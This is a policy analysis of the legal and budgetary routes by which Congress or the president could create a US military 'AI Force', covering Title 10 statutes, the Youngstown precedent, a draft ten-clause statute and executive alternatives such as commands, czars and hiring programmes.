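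The shortage of specialists is real, but Congress and the Pentagon could address it more cheaply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* proposes AI careers within each existing service for both troops and civilians. The group, which campaigns on AI policy, also wants higher pay for AI staff in national security jobs, outside the normal civil service limits. It wants Congress to charter a reserve of outside experts whose security clearances would be processed in advance. Under this plan, an AI specialist in the Navy would remain a sailor who knew ships, and could win promotion for technical work.

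### What an AI Force could inherit

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the nearest thing the Pentagon has to a headquarters for AI. The deputy secretary of defense established it in December 2021, and it absorbed the earlier Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It advises the secretary, spreads AI tools through the department and oversees their safe use, but it has no troops of its own to send on operations.

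The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has been moved within the department several times. It originally reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts warned that this would push AI aside. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that working under the chief technology officer allowed it to "move much more quickly".

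Defense Secretary Hegseth reorganised the department's technology offices again in January 2026 and issued an AI strategy built around seven priority projects. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the old AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the new boundaries between the offices looked unclear and that he expected "friction ahead". His successor, Mike Groen, agreed and looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code". Building an AI Force from these offices would require another reorganisation.

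On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its programmes and contracts continued as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that after the change the office's website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes. An anonymous source told her that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon would not give her a current list of its leaders.

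The office's most valuable asset is probably the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and battlefield information to help commanders direct operations. It grew out of a project that the department began in 2017 to find objects in images and video. An AI Force could take over the office that manages Maven, but it would still depend on Palantir, the data company that builds the software, and most of the system's users would still be in the other services.

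An AI Force tasked with looking for wrongdoing would also need people who can test AI systems and judge their risks. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division does related work, overseeing the safety, legality and ethics of the military's AI. GAO found in its October review that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. The ten posts belong to this division alone, though news reports could give the impression that they were the staff of the Pentagon's whole AI office.

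The shortage contributed to delays. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete as of April. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and define the council's duties and how often it should meet.

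The Space Force began with an entire Air Force command, and a Cyber Force could begin with the teams that already serve Cyber Command. Most of the military's AI users are scattered among other units and have other jobs. Curi noted that far fewer federal employees work only on AI than worked on space. An AI service could take over the CDAO, but it would have to recruit most of its members from outside or persuade the existing services to give up specialists they need.

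## What a new military service for AI would require in law

Only Congress can create a military service, so making the AI Force one would require a new law. That law would have to amend several statutes that list the existing services by name, but it could still be fairly short if it put the new service inside an existing military department. The annual defence bill would be the most likely way to pass it.

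### Congress's powers and the president's

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress "raise and support Armies", "provide and maintain a Navy" and make rules for both. It also limits any appropriation for an army to two years, so each new Congress must decide again whether to fund one. The text doesn't mention aircraft or satellites, but Congress has relied on the same powers to create the Air Force and the Space Force, and could rely on them equally well to create an AI service.

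Article II makes the president commander in chief, which puts him in charge of whatever forces Congress has provided. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that Congress cannot deprive the president of command, but "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". Article II also lets the president appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent, but only to offices established by law, so Congress would have to create the post before Trump could choose a general to lead an AI service.

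Roll Call's *Trump's Space Force Order Would Need Congressional Action* (2018) pointed out that the Space Force would need a law to take over duties from the Army, Navy and Air Force, and might need one to create positions and set personnel policies. An AI service would probably have more trouble taking over duties, because all the existing services use AI.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Truman's lawyers argued that a commander in chief could do this to keep the troops supplied. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown* the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order 6–3, ruling that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized it.

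Jackson was one of the six, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He judged a president's power by what Congress had done on the subject. A president who acts with Congress's authorization has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he has only his own power and acts in a "zone of twilight", where Congress's failure to act may in practice invite him to act. If he defies Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no right to interfere.

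Jackson thought the steel seizure defied Congress, which had passed three laws on how the government could take private property, none of which Truman had used. An order creating an AI service would probably fail for the same reason, because Congress has already legislated on which armed forces exist, who leads them and how many people they may have. A court could hardly find that Congress had no right to pass those laws, since the Constitution expressly gives it the power to raise armies.

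### The best argument for an order

*Youngstown* is an imperfect precedent, however. Truman seized private property, whereas a president who moved soldiers and programs into an AI Force would be reorganizing a military he already commands. The president's lawyers could also argue that Congress had authorized the order in Title 10.

The legal path would probably start with section 111 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, which lists the parts of the Department of Defense. Besides the military departments and the combatant commands, the list includes "such other offices, agencies, activities, and commands" as the president may establish. He has to notify Congress within 60 days of creating one but does not need its approval.

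Section 125 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the president more power in an emergency. If he decides that hostilities or an imminent threat make it necessary, he can transfer any duty that the law assigns to a part of the Defense Department, including the main duties of each service. This condition might not be hard to meet, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* refers to US military operations during 2026, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a president's judgment about a military threat.

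Jackson wanted to give presidents the "widest latitude" in commanding the armed forces against foreign enemies. A president could therefore put a general in charge of most of the military's AI work, staff a headquarters with troops on loan and call it the AI Force. If Congress did not object, he could cite its silence as consent.

This is a good argument for a new command or agency, but a weak one for a new service. Section 111 lets the president add offices and commands, but does not mention armed forces. Section 125 lets him move duties between existing organisations, but only until the hostilities or threat ends. Title 10 also defines "armed forces" with the word "means" and a list of the six services. Its drafters used "includes" for lists they wanted to leave open, as a rule in the same section makes clear. A soldier whom the president assigned to the AI Force would still have an Army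 contract and go before an Army promotion board.

Jackson also offered this latitude mainly for force "turned against the outside world". He refused to extend it to a president who used his military powers in a domestic industrial dispute. Trump wrote that the AI Force would look for wrongdoing in an American industry, so Jackson's opinion would help him less than it would help a president preparing for war.

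No president appears to have tried to create an armed force by order alone, so no court has ruled on whether a president can. But Trump would probably lose a court challenge if he tried, given the text of Title 10.

### The Army Air Forces and the 1947 Act

The Army Air Forces of the Second World War show how far a president can go without creating a new service. The War Department set them up in June 1941 and placed them above the Air Corps, an Army branch that Congress had established in 1926. After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let President Franklin Roosevelt move functions between government agencies until six months after the war. In February 1942 he used this law and his authority as commander in chief to reorganise the Army into ground forces, air forces and a supply organisation.

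By March 1944 Roosevelt had given the Army Air Forces most of the independence of a service. They had 2.4 million members, nearly twice the number Congress authorized for the Defense Department's entire active-duty force in fiscal year 2026. Their commander, General Henry Arnold, sat with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which did not yet have a basis in statute either.

Even so, its members belonged to the Army, and the Air Corps continued to exist in law. Roosevelt's powers to reorganise would also expire after the war. In December 1945 Truman asked Congress for a single defence department with an air force equal to the Army and the Navy. Congress took 19 months to agree, partly because the Navy feared losing its aircraft and the Marines. Truman signed the National Security Act on 26 July 1947, and the Air Force became a separate service on 18 September.

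Roosevelt had a recent act of Congress behind the 1942 reorganisation, which supporters of presidential power could cite as a precedent. Trump would have only section 125, which is narrower because it covers the Department of Defense alone. Truman spent a year and a half persuading Congress to create a permanent air force, which he would not have needed to do if executive orders had been enough.

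### Where the law lists the services

The table shows the main lists that Congress would have to amend.

| Provision | What it lists now | Change for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 101: "armed forces" | Six services | Add the AI Force |
| Title 10, section 101: "Secretary concerned" | The civilian secretary responsible for each service | Name a secretary for the AI Force |
| Title 10, section 111 | The parts of the Department of Defense | Amend only for a new military department |
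| Title 10, section 115 | The services whose end strength Congress must set | Add the AI Force, and set a number each year |
| Title 10, section 151 | Eight members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Add the AI Force's chief, if Congress wants the chief to have a seat |
| Title 37, section 101 | The armed forces and uniformed services, for military pay | Add the AI Force |

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (section 101) affects the most other laws. Many provisions, including parts of the military's criminal code, refer to "the armed forces" without naming each service, so adding the AI Force to the definition would bring it under all of them at once. Other provisions give powers over personnel to the "Secretary concerned". If Congress did not specify who this was for the AI Force, nobody would clearly have the authority to, for example, discharge one of its members.

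The U.S. Code's section on the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Section 151) lists the members by office, so a president cannot add a member by inviting another general to the meetings. The commander of an AI headquarters could still advise the president, but would not have a member's legal right to send him a dissenting opinion through the chairman.

End strength is the most serious obstacle to creating a service without Congress. Section 115 of the U.S. Code (*Personnel strengths*) bars Congress from appropriating money for the active-duty personnel of any armed force except the Coast Guard unless a law has set that force's end strength for the year. A president cannot override this rule, though a later appropriations act could, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The secretary of defense can raise or lower a service's end strength by up to 3 per cent in the national interest, according to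 the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but an AI Force created without Congress would have no end strength to adjust.

Title 37, which governs military pay, also lists the armed forces by name in Section 101, as the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) shows. Military OneSource's *Defining Armed Forces in State Policy* explains that service members may qualify for state benefits only if the state's own definition of "armed forces" covers them. Congress could not fix that by amending Title 10, so a member of the AI Force might lose a state benefit until the state legislature updated its law.

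### A minimal AI Force statute

Suppose Congress wanted a 5,000-person AI service inside the Department of the Army, where Senator Gillibrand wanted to put the Cyber Force. The law would need roughly these ten clauses.

| Clause | What it would do | What would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establishment | "There is established a United States AI Force as an armed force within the Department of the Army." | The AI Force would be an ordinary office or command, which a later secretary could close |
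| 2. Definitions | Add the AI Force to the lists in Titles 10 and 37, with the secretary of the Army as its "Secretary concerned" | Laws on discipline, pay and personnel might not apply |
| 3. Functions | Make the service responsible for preparing people to build, test and protect military AI systems, and name the duties it takes from other offices | Other offices would keep their legal duties, and the service might have little to do |
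| 4. Chief | Create the office of a four-star chief, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent | The president would have no post to fill |
| 5. Joint Chiefs | Add the chief to section 151 | The service could operate, but without a seat for its chief |
| 6. Members | Allow the service to enlist people, appoint officers and accept transfers, under the Army's rules on pay, promotion and retirement | Nobody could join |
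| 7. End strength | Authorize 5,000 members as of 30 September 2028 | Section 115 would bar money for their pay |
| 8. Funding | Authorize money, for a separate appropriations act to provide | The service would have no agreed budget, and without the appropriation it could not operate |
| 9. Law enforcement | Say whether members may investigate crimes and make arrests | Members would have no police powers, and the limits on them would be unclear |
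| 10. Transition | Set deadlines, appoint a temporary head, and move contracts, equipment and records | Existing offices could delay handing anything over |

Clause 1 copies the sentence that made the Space Force a separate armed force in 2019. Clauses 1, 4, 6 and 7 are the most important because they create the service, provide for its leader and members, and allow Congress to pay them. Congress could leave out clause 5 or delay the seat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a year as it did with the Space Force.

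The clause on functions would have to be specific. Section 125 bars the secretary of defense from substantially transferring a duty that the law gives to a particular official or organisation, except during hostilities or when assigning new weapons. If Congress only directed the AI Force to "support" military AI, the secretary could give it work that he controls, but he could not transfer to it duties that Congress had assigned elsewhere. If Congress instead made the AI Force responsible for all military AI, the clause might appear to take maintenance software away from the Air Force and targeting software from the Army.

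The Ogles amendment for a Cyber Force, which was before the House in June, contains versions of most of these clauses and shows how easy they are to get wrong. It would add the new commandant to the Joint Chiefs as number eight on the statutory list, a place the chief of space operations already holds. It would also give the commandant the same status under section 151 as the head of the Coast Guard, whom that section does not mention. Congress's lawyers could easily correct both errors. Ogles seems to have expected gaps, because his amendment would require the secretaries of defense and homeland security to send Congress a list of further amendments within 180 days.

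The amendment also requires the commandant to come from the Cyber Force's own senior officers, but a new service would have none. Ogles dealt with this by letting the secretary of homeland security choose a temporary head. A statute for the AI Force could do the same, or allow the first chief to come from any service. Either solution would need to be in the statute, because an eligibility rule would otherwise bind the president.

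#### Paying the members

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), has a separate personnel account for each service. The Army's account contains about $56.1 billion for "members of the Army on active duty". Members of an AI Force would not be members of the Army, even if the same civilian secretary ran both. Congress would have to either allow the Army's account to be used for them or give the AI Force its own account, as it does for the Marine Corps within the Department of the Navy.

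Staffing an AI service with 5,000 people would cost about $1 billion a year in 2020 dollars, based on the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 average of $198,600 for each full-time Air Force position. This estimate excludes computers and contracts, which could cost more than the staff.

#### Police powers

Exempting the AI Force from the Posse Comitatus Act's ban on enforcing civilian law would not give its members the power to search an office or arrest an executive. Congress would have to grant those powers separately. Ogles's amendment grants such powers to the Cyber Force but requires members to use them in cooperation with the Department of Justice. It also forbids the Cyber Force to collect Americans' communications except under existing surveillance laws.

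Congress could copy these provisions if it wanted the AI Force to do the work Trump described. It would also have to decide which offences the force could investigate. Federal law defines cybercrime fairly well but has no similar category of AI crime. The Federal Trade Commission, a civilian agency, would normally handle an AI company suspected of deceiving its customers.

### Three places to put the service

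The simplest choice would be to put the new service in an existing military department, as with the Space Force and Gillibrand's proposed Cyber Force under the Army, because it could share the department's secretary and support staff. A separate cyber service also had some backing in the House. The Association of Defense Communities' *Gillibrand Pushes for 'Cyber Force' Under Army* (2026) names Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, among those calling for one.

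The new service would, however, compete with a much larger one for the secretary's attention and money. The Department of the Air Force already runs two services and has struggled to give the Space Force enough support staff, which makes it a poor choice for a third. The Department of the Army would be more practical, but its secretary would have to weigh the needs of AI engineers against those of 454,000 active-duty soldiers.

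A separate Department of the AI Force would need its own secretary, a full set of senior civilians and its own budget request. Congress would have to add it to the list of military departments in section 101, to section 111, and to Title 5 of the U.S. Code, where *Military departments* lists only the Army, Navy and Air Force. In its 2019 study of space organisations, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a separate department would need about 1,000 to 1,300 more new positions than a service inside the Air Force's department. That increase would equal about a fifth to a quarter of the size of a 5,000-person AI service.

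The remaining choice is to put the service outside the Pentagon, as Ogles proposed for the Cyber Force. This would fit the investigative work Trump described, but the law would be harder to write. Section 115 exempts only the Coast Guard from its rule on pay, so Congress would have to set an end strength for the AI Force or add another exemption. Ogles's text does neither, though it requires further authorization before the Cyber Force can begin operations.

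A service outside the Pentagon would probably also take longer to set up. Ogles's amendment would have given the Department of Homeland Security two years to develop a plan, and the two departments another 180 days to tell Congress how they would pay for it. The funding plan was supposed to start with fiscal year 2028, but if Congress had passed the amendment in December 2026, the departments could have met every deadline and still delivered the plan after that fiscal year ended.

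Congress could also create a uniformed service that is not an armed force. The Public Health Service and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration each have a corps of commissioned officers. Under Title 10, both corps are "uniformed services" but not "armed forces". A similar AI corps could offer specialists ranks and a career, and lend them to agencies across the government. Creating one would still require an act of Congress, because Titles 10 and 37 name the existing corps.

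A service under the Army would be the easiest of these to create. A service or corps in a civilian department would be closer to what Trump wrote, but an ordinary civilian office could do most of its work without ranks or uniforms.

### Routes through Congress

#### The annual defence bill

The NDAA, which Congress used to create the Space Force, would be the obvious route, but the bill for fiscal year 2027 was well advanced when Trump announced the AI Force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate versions, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, already set the end strengths the administration had requested for the five services in the Department of Defense. These totaled 1,342,900 people, with none for an AI service.

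Supporters could still have tried to add an AI Force provision on the Senate floor or in the final negotiations. Negotiators are supposed to settle differences between the House and Senate bills rather than add new subjects, but congressional leaders can get around this by writing the final text informally and asking both chambers to approve it. Supporters would still have needed a written provision to add. Waiting for the fiscal year 2028 bill would give the administration time to write one and the armed services committees time to hold hearings.

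#### A separate bill

Congress could also create the AI Force in a separate law, as it passed the National Security Act of 1947 separately from the annual funding bills. But a separate bill would be easier to block than the NDAA. Opponents in the Senate can usually stop a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and a separate bill would lack the other provisions that attract votes for the NDAA. Gillibrand's Cyber Force proposal lost by one vote in committee despite the years of studies behind it.

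If the bill gave the AI Force police powers, the judiciary committees would probably want to examine it too. A service in the Department of Homeland Security would involve the homeland security committees. Ogles would have required the Cyber Force's funding plan to go to both those committees and the armed services committees.

#### A reconciliation bill

Reconciliation looks attractive because it avoids the need for 60 votes in the Senate, and it has become an important source of defence money. Defense Daily reported that Trump had urged the Senate to pass a $350 billion defence reconciliation bill in the lame-duck session between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. Such a bill could include money for AI computers, software and contractors.

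A reconciliation bill probably could not create a service. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to a change in policy. Overruling a successful objection takes 60 votes. Clauses that establish an armed force, define its duties and give its chief a seat on the Joint Chiefs are changes in policy. The service would cost money, but most of it would come from later appropriations. Supporters could attach a large sum to the establishment clause and argue that this made it budgetary, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, would be unlikely to agree.

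One-time money is also a poor way to pay for a permanent workforce. The Senate Appropriations Committee made a similar point about defence in general, writing that the military needs "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". Its *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into the regular annual bill. An AI service that began with reconciliation money would need regular appropriations as soon as that money ran out.

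#### The old reorganisation power

For much of the twentieth century, federal law let presidents reorganise the government more quickly by submitting plans that took effect unless Congress objected. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower used such a plan to abolish several defence boards and add six assistant secretaries of defense. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undermined this procedure, Congress changed the law so that both chambers had to approve each plan. The president's power to submit plans expired at the end of 1984.

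In February 2025 two Republicans, Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative James Comer of Kentucky, introduced bills to revive this power. It would appeal to Trump because the Senate could not delay a vote on a plan indefinitely, so 51 votes would be enough to approve it. But the bills would have restored the power only until 31 December 2026, little more than three months after his post.

Even a longer revival of the old law might not help Trump create a service, because the law did not allow a reorganization plan to give an agency functions that no existing statute authorized. Raising a new armed force would almost certainly be such a function. A president could use a plan to merge the government's existing AI offices if Congress approved it.

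## What the president could set up without a new law

Trump could give the name "AI Force" to several kinds of organization or programme without waiting for Congress. He could create a combatant command, have the secretary of defense set up an agency, appoint a White House adviser with a staff, start a hiring programme, or assign the work to existing agencies by memorandum. Each would depend on powers and money that Congress had already provided for other purposes.

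### A combatant command

Section 161 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the president to establish combatant commands and, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide what forces each will have. The code requires him to notify Congress within 60 days after creating a command. Congress later added a briefing requirement, according to a summary by the legal reference site PolicyRisk. Neither requirement applies when hostilities are underway or imminent. Congress cannot veto a new command, but it can refuse to fund one.

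Trump's 2018 memorandum on Space Command, reprinted in the U.S. Code, cites this section and his authority as commander in chief. The section also covers the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026. A president can close a command just as easily. In January 2011, Barack Obama approved the closure of Joint Forces Command, which had trained units from different services to work together, with a short memorandum reprinted in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

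According to PolicyRisk, the secretaries of the military departments assign troops to a command as the secretary of defense directs, and unassigned troops stay with their department. The services would still recruit, train and equip an AI command's troops, as they do for Space Command.

Congress has twice given a command more control than this by law. After a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, many lawmakers concluded that the services were neglecting their special operations units. In 1986, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress required the president to create Special Operations Command. It also gave the commander responsibility for writing doctrine, training troops, preparing a budget and buying specialised equipment, which are usually a service's jobs. The president could not have moved all of these jobs by memorandum, because Title 10 assigns training and equipping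 to the secretaries of the military departments.

Cyber Command followed a slower version of the same path. It began as part of Strategic Command and depended on other organisations to buy what it needed. In 2015 Congress passed a law letting it spend up to $75 million a year on its own purchases, and in 2016 Congress gave it powers modelled on those of Special Operations Command. It did not get control of the budget for most of its cyber teams until fiscal year 2024.

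An AI command with powers like these would be the closest Trump could get to a new service without creating one. But on his own he could establish only its headquarters. Congress would have to give it the power to train its people and buy its software. Even with such powers, Special Operations Command still relies on the services to recruit and promote its members.

### An agency inside the Department of Defense

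The secretary of defense has "authority, direction, and control" over the department, and can create, merge or close many of its offices without asking Congress. Section 191 of Title 10 also lets him set up a single agency to provide a supply or service that more than one military department needs. Providing AI tools to all the services fits that description well.

Agencies that begin this way can last. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara created the Defense Supply Agency in 1961 to buy food, fuel and other common goods for all the services, and it still exists as the Defense Logistics Agency. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by memorandum in June 2018, but the department folded it into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office less than four years later. The supply agency had a plainer job, and the services could not easily do without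 it once they had handed over their purchasing.

The main limit is section 125, which bans substantially transferring duties fixed by law. Hegseth could combine the Super Intelligence Office with other technology offices, call the result the AI Force, and tell the Army to use its software. But he could not give the AI Force the Army's legal duty to recruit and train soldiers, or the job of the director of operational test and evaluation, whom Congress put in charge of independent weapons testing in 1983. The AI Force could run its own tests of a targeting system, but the director would still have to judge whether the system worked.

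The word "substantially" leaves some room for argument. A secretary could keep a duty formally assigned to the same office while moving most of the people and money for it elsewhere. Officials who lost staff and funding this way would rarely go to court, so the armed services committees would be more likely than a judge to stop the secretary.

### A White House office or "czar"

Title 3 of the U.S. Code allows a president to hire White House advisers without Senate confirmation and largely outside the civil service rules, but limits how many may receive the highest salaries. He can also create an office by executive order, or a temporary organisation to work on a specific project for up to three years.

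The clearest recent example is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which was not a department despite its name. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump renamed the United States Digital Service, an existing White House technology office, as the US DOGE Service. He also added a temporary organisation that was due to end on 4 July 2026. Starting from an existing office gave the new body staff, offices and some money at once. An order creating an AI Force could use an existing AI office in the same way.

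Elon Musk was the public face of DOGE, and agencies cut staff and cancelled contracts at its urging. But when several states sued, a White House official told the court that Musk had no formal authority to make government decisions and could only advise the president and pass on the president's directions. The administration had a legal reason to describe his role so narrowly. Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must hold an office covered by the Constitution's appointment rules, and a White House adviser holds no such office.

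An AI czar would be in the same position. He could call agencies to meetings, draft orders for the president to sign, and direct his own staff, but he could not sue a company, issue a binding regulation or spend another agency's money. For example, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave David Sacks, then the czar, a consulting role, but it told the attorney general to set up the task force that would challenge the laws in court, because the Justice Department has the power to sue.

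The czar would have no place in the military chain of command either. Title 10 lets the president change that chain, but putting an unconfirmed adviser in charge of troops would raise the same appointment problem.

A czar with Trump's support could get more done than the job's formal powers alone would allow, because agency heads who ignored the czar would risk being fired by the president. The czar would lose that influence if Trump withdrew his support.

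### A civilian hiring programme

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. OPM wanted to hire 1,000 people for the first class, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Recruits would spend up to two years at agencies such as the Treasury or the Department of Defense, modernising software and helping to introduce AI.

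The programme's legal basis is Schedule A, a hiring authority that lets agencies skip some of the usual civil service procedures. Ordinary hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency does its own hiring, chooses the projects and pays the salaries. Congress had provided no money specifically for the programme. LawAI suggested that it should, since agencies might otherwise struggle to pay for unplanned hires.

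About thirty companies agreed to help, and OPM listed Anduril, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the first partners. The companies can offer training or nominate their own employees, who are expected to take unpaid leave or resign from the company to work for the government. LawAI thought the conflict-of-interest rules might deter senior engineers, whose pay often includes company shares.

A more basic weakness of splitting the work between OPM and the agencies is that the agencies may not hire the people OPM selects. In an older scheme with a similar structure, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, about half the finalists over ten years never got a federal job. In June 2026 Scott Kupor, OPM's director, was urging agencies to use the lists of candidates they already had before advertising similar jobs. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, counted 911 people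 available through the Tech Force: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. They had passed their assessments, but agencies still had to choose and hire them. All the posts were at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main civil service pay scale, which is surprisingly senior for a programme meant largely for people early in their careers.

OPM has since used the name for smaller versions at particular agencies. In guidance dated 30 July, it told agencies to use the Tech Force and offshoots "such as NASA Force and War Force", Bordoloi (2026) reported for CDO Magazine. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* adds that agencies had to include technology hiring in staffing plans due on 30 September.

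An AI Force of this kind could start within months. Its members would have whatever powers their own agency gave them, so an engineer at the Federal Trade Commission could help investigate an AI company, while one at the Department of Agriculture could not. They would have no common commander, and most would leave after two years.

### A presidential memorandum

A president can also assign the work without creating a new body. Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. In that memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the department's policy on autonomous weapons. He gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days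 to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly get the most advanced AI models from several companies.

He also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policy. Under that policy, no company should be able to disable or substantially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the policy to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). This gives a president considerable influence, but only over companies that want government business.

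The part most like an AI Force is a planned "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside the government, who would help agencies when needed. Trump gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" it. The deadline was only for starting work. The memorandum does not set the members' pay, number or legal status. Agencies could probably hire some of them as temporary experts under existing law, but requiring members to report for duty, as military reservists must, would take an act of Congress.

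Trump made the whole memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard condition in such documents. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum-25, which President Joe Biden had issued less than 20 months earlier. A later president could replace Trump's just as quickly, although contracts that agencies had already signed would continue under their existing terms.

### Limits on the money

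Congress usually authorizes a program before appropriating money for it, but this sequence comes largely from House and Senate rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* explains. Congress can depart from it, so a single line in an appropriations act could fund an AI Force even if no law had established one. Without that line, an AI Force created by order would have to use money that Congress gave to other organisations.

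#### Spending in advance

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit the government to pay before it has the money. If Trump announced 2,000 jobs at an AI Force and an official signed contracts for them without funds, the official would break the law. Penalties range from a reprimand to two years in prison for a deliberate violation, though apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted.

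The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary work, with some exceptions. An AI company could not lend the AI Force unpaid engineers unless one of those exceptions applied.

#### The one-year rule

An agency that has existed for more than a year may not pay its expenses out of general funds "without a specific appropriation or specific authorization by law", according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 1347*. A president cannot restart that year by replacing an agency created by executive order with one that does much the same work, because the law treats the second as having existed since the first began. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 1347* also bars other agencies from paying for substantially the same work in its place.

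Senator Richard Russell of Georgia proposed this rule in 1944 to stop President Franklin Roosevelt from keeping agencies running without Congress's approval. His main target was the Fair Employment Practice Committee, which Roosevelt had created by executive order to fight racial discrimination in war industries. Once the rule took effect, the committee needed money from Congress. Congress funded it for two more years, and it closed in 1946.

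If Trump opened an independent AI Force on 1 January 2027, he could use existing funds for it until the end of the year but would then need Congress's support. This rule would probably matter less for a combatant command, since Congress has already authorized the president to create commands. It would also matter less for an office that already has its own funding and is only renamed. A president who wanted to avoid the rule would therefore do better to put the AI Force inside an existing organisation.

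#### Moving money between accounts

Agencies may spend an appropriation only on its stated purpose, and may move money between accounts only if a law allows it. The annual defence appropriations act normally lets the Department of Defense move several billion dollars, but only for more urgent, unforeseen military needs, and not for anything Congress has refused to fund. If Congress rejected a budget request for the AI Force, the department could not lawfully use this power to pay for it.

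Trump has tested these limits before. In 2019, after Congress gave him much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, the Defense Department used its transfer power to move $2.5 billion to it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful. But the Supreme Court had already allowed construction to continue during the case, and President Biden stopped the project before the justices made a final decision. An AI Force that began with transferred money could be running for a year or two before a court decided whether the transfer was legal.

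Borrowing staff is simpler. Agencies can lend employees to the White House, which has to start reimbursing their salaries after 180 days in a fiscal year. Combined with the one-year rule, this makes it fairly easy for a president to start a small AI office but much harder to keep a large one.

### The "Department of War"

Trump's renaming of the Department of Defense shows the limits of changing a name by executive order. Executive Order 14347, signed on 5 September 2025, allows officials to use "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles. The legal names remain in force until Congress changes them, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). Hegseth can therefore use the new title, but he still exercises powers that the law gives to the secretary of defense.

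The Pentagon asked Congress to make the change official. In June 2026 every Republican present at a House Armed Services Committee meeting voted for it and every Democrat voted against it, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The full House approved the name on 22 July in its defence bill, by 216 votes to 212. The bill usually gets much more bipartisan support, but Democrats also objected to its large increase in military spending, according to PBS's *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had included the name in its own version. The measure remained stalled in the Senate, according to the headline of Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

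Congress still had not enacted the change in late October, when Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, publicly urged lawmakers to keep it in the final bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) used the old name in its November draft, which funds "the Department of Defense".

The Pentagon estimated that legally changing its name would cost nearly $52 million. The Congressional Budget Office thought it could cost hundreds of millions, depending on how the department carried it out, while a limited use of the new title would cost about $10 million. The Pentagon wanted the change and had an interest in a low estimate, but the cost also depends heavily on how quickly it replaces signs, forms and software.

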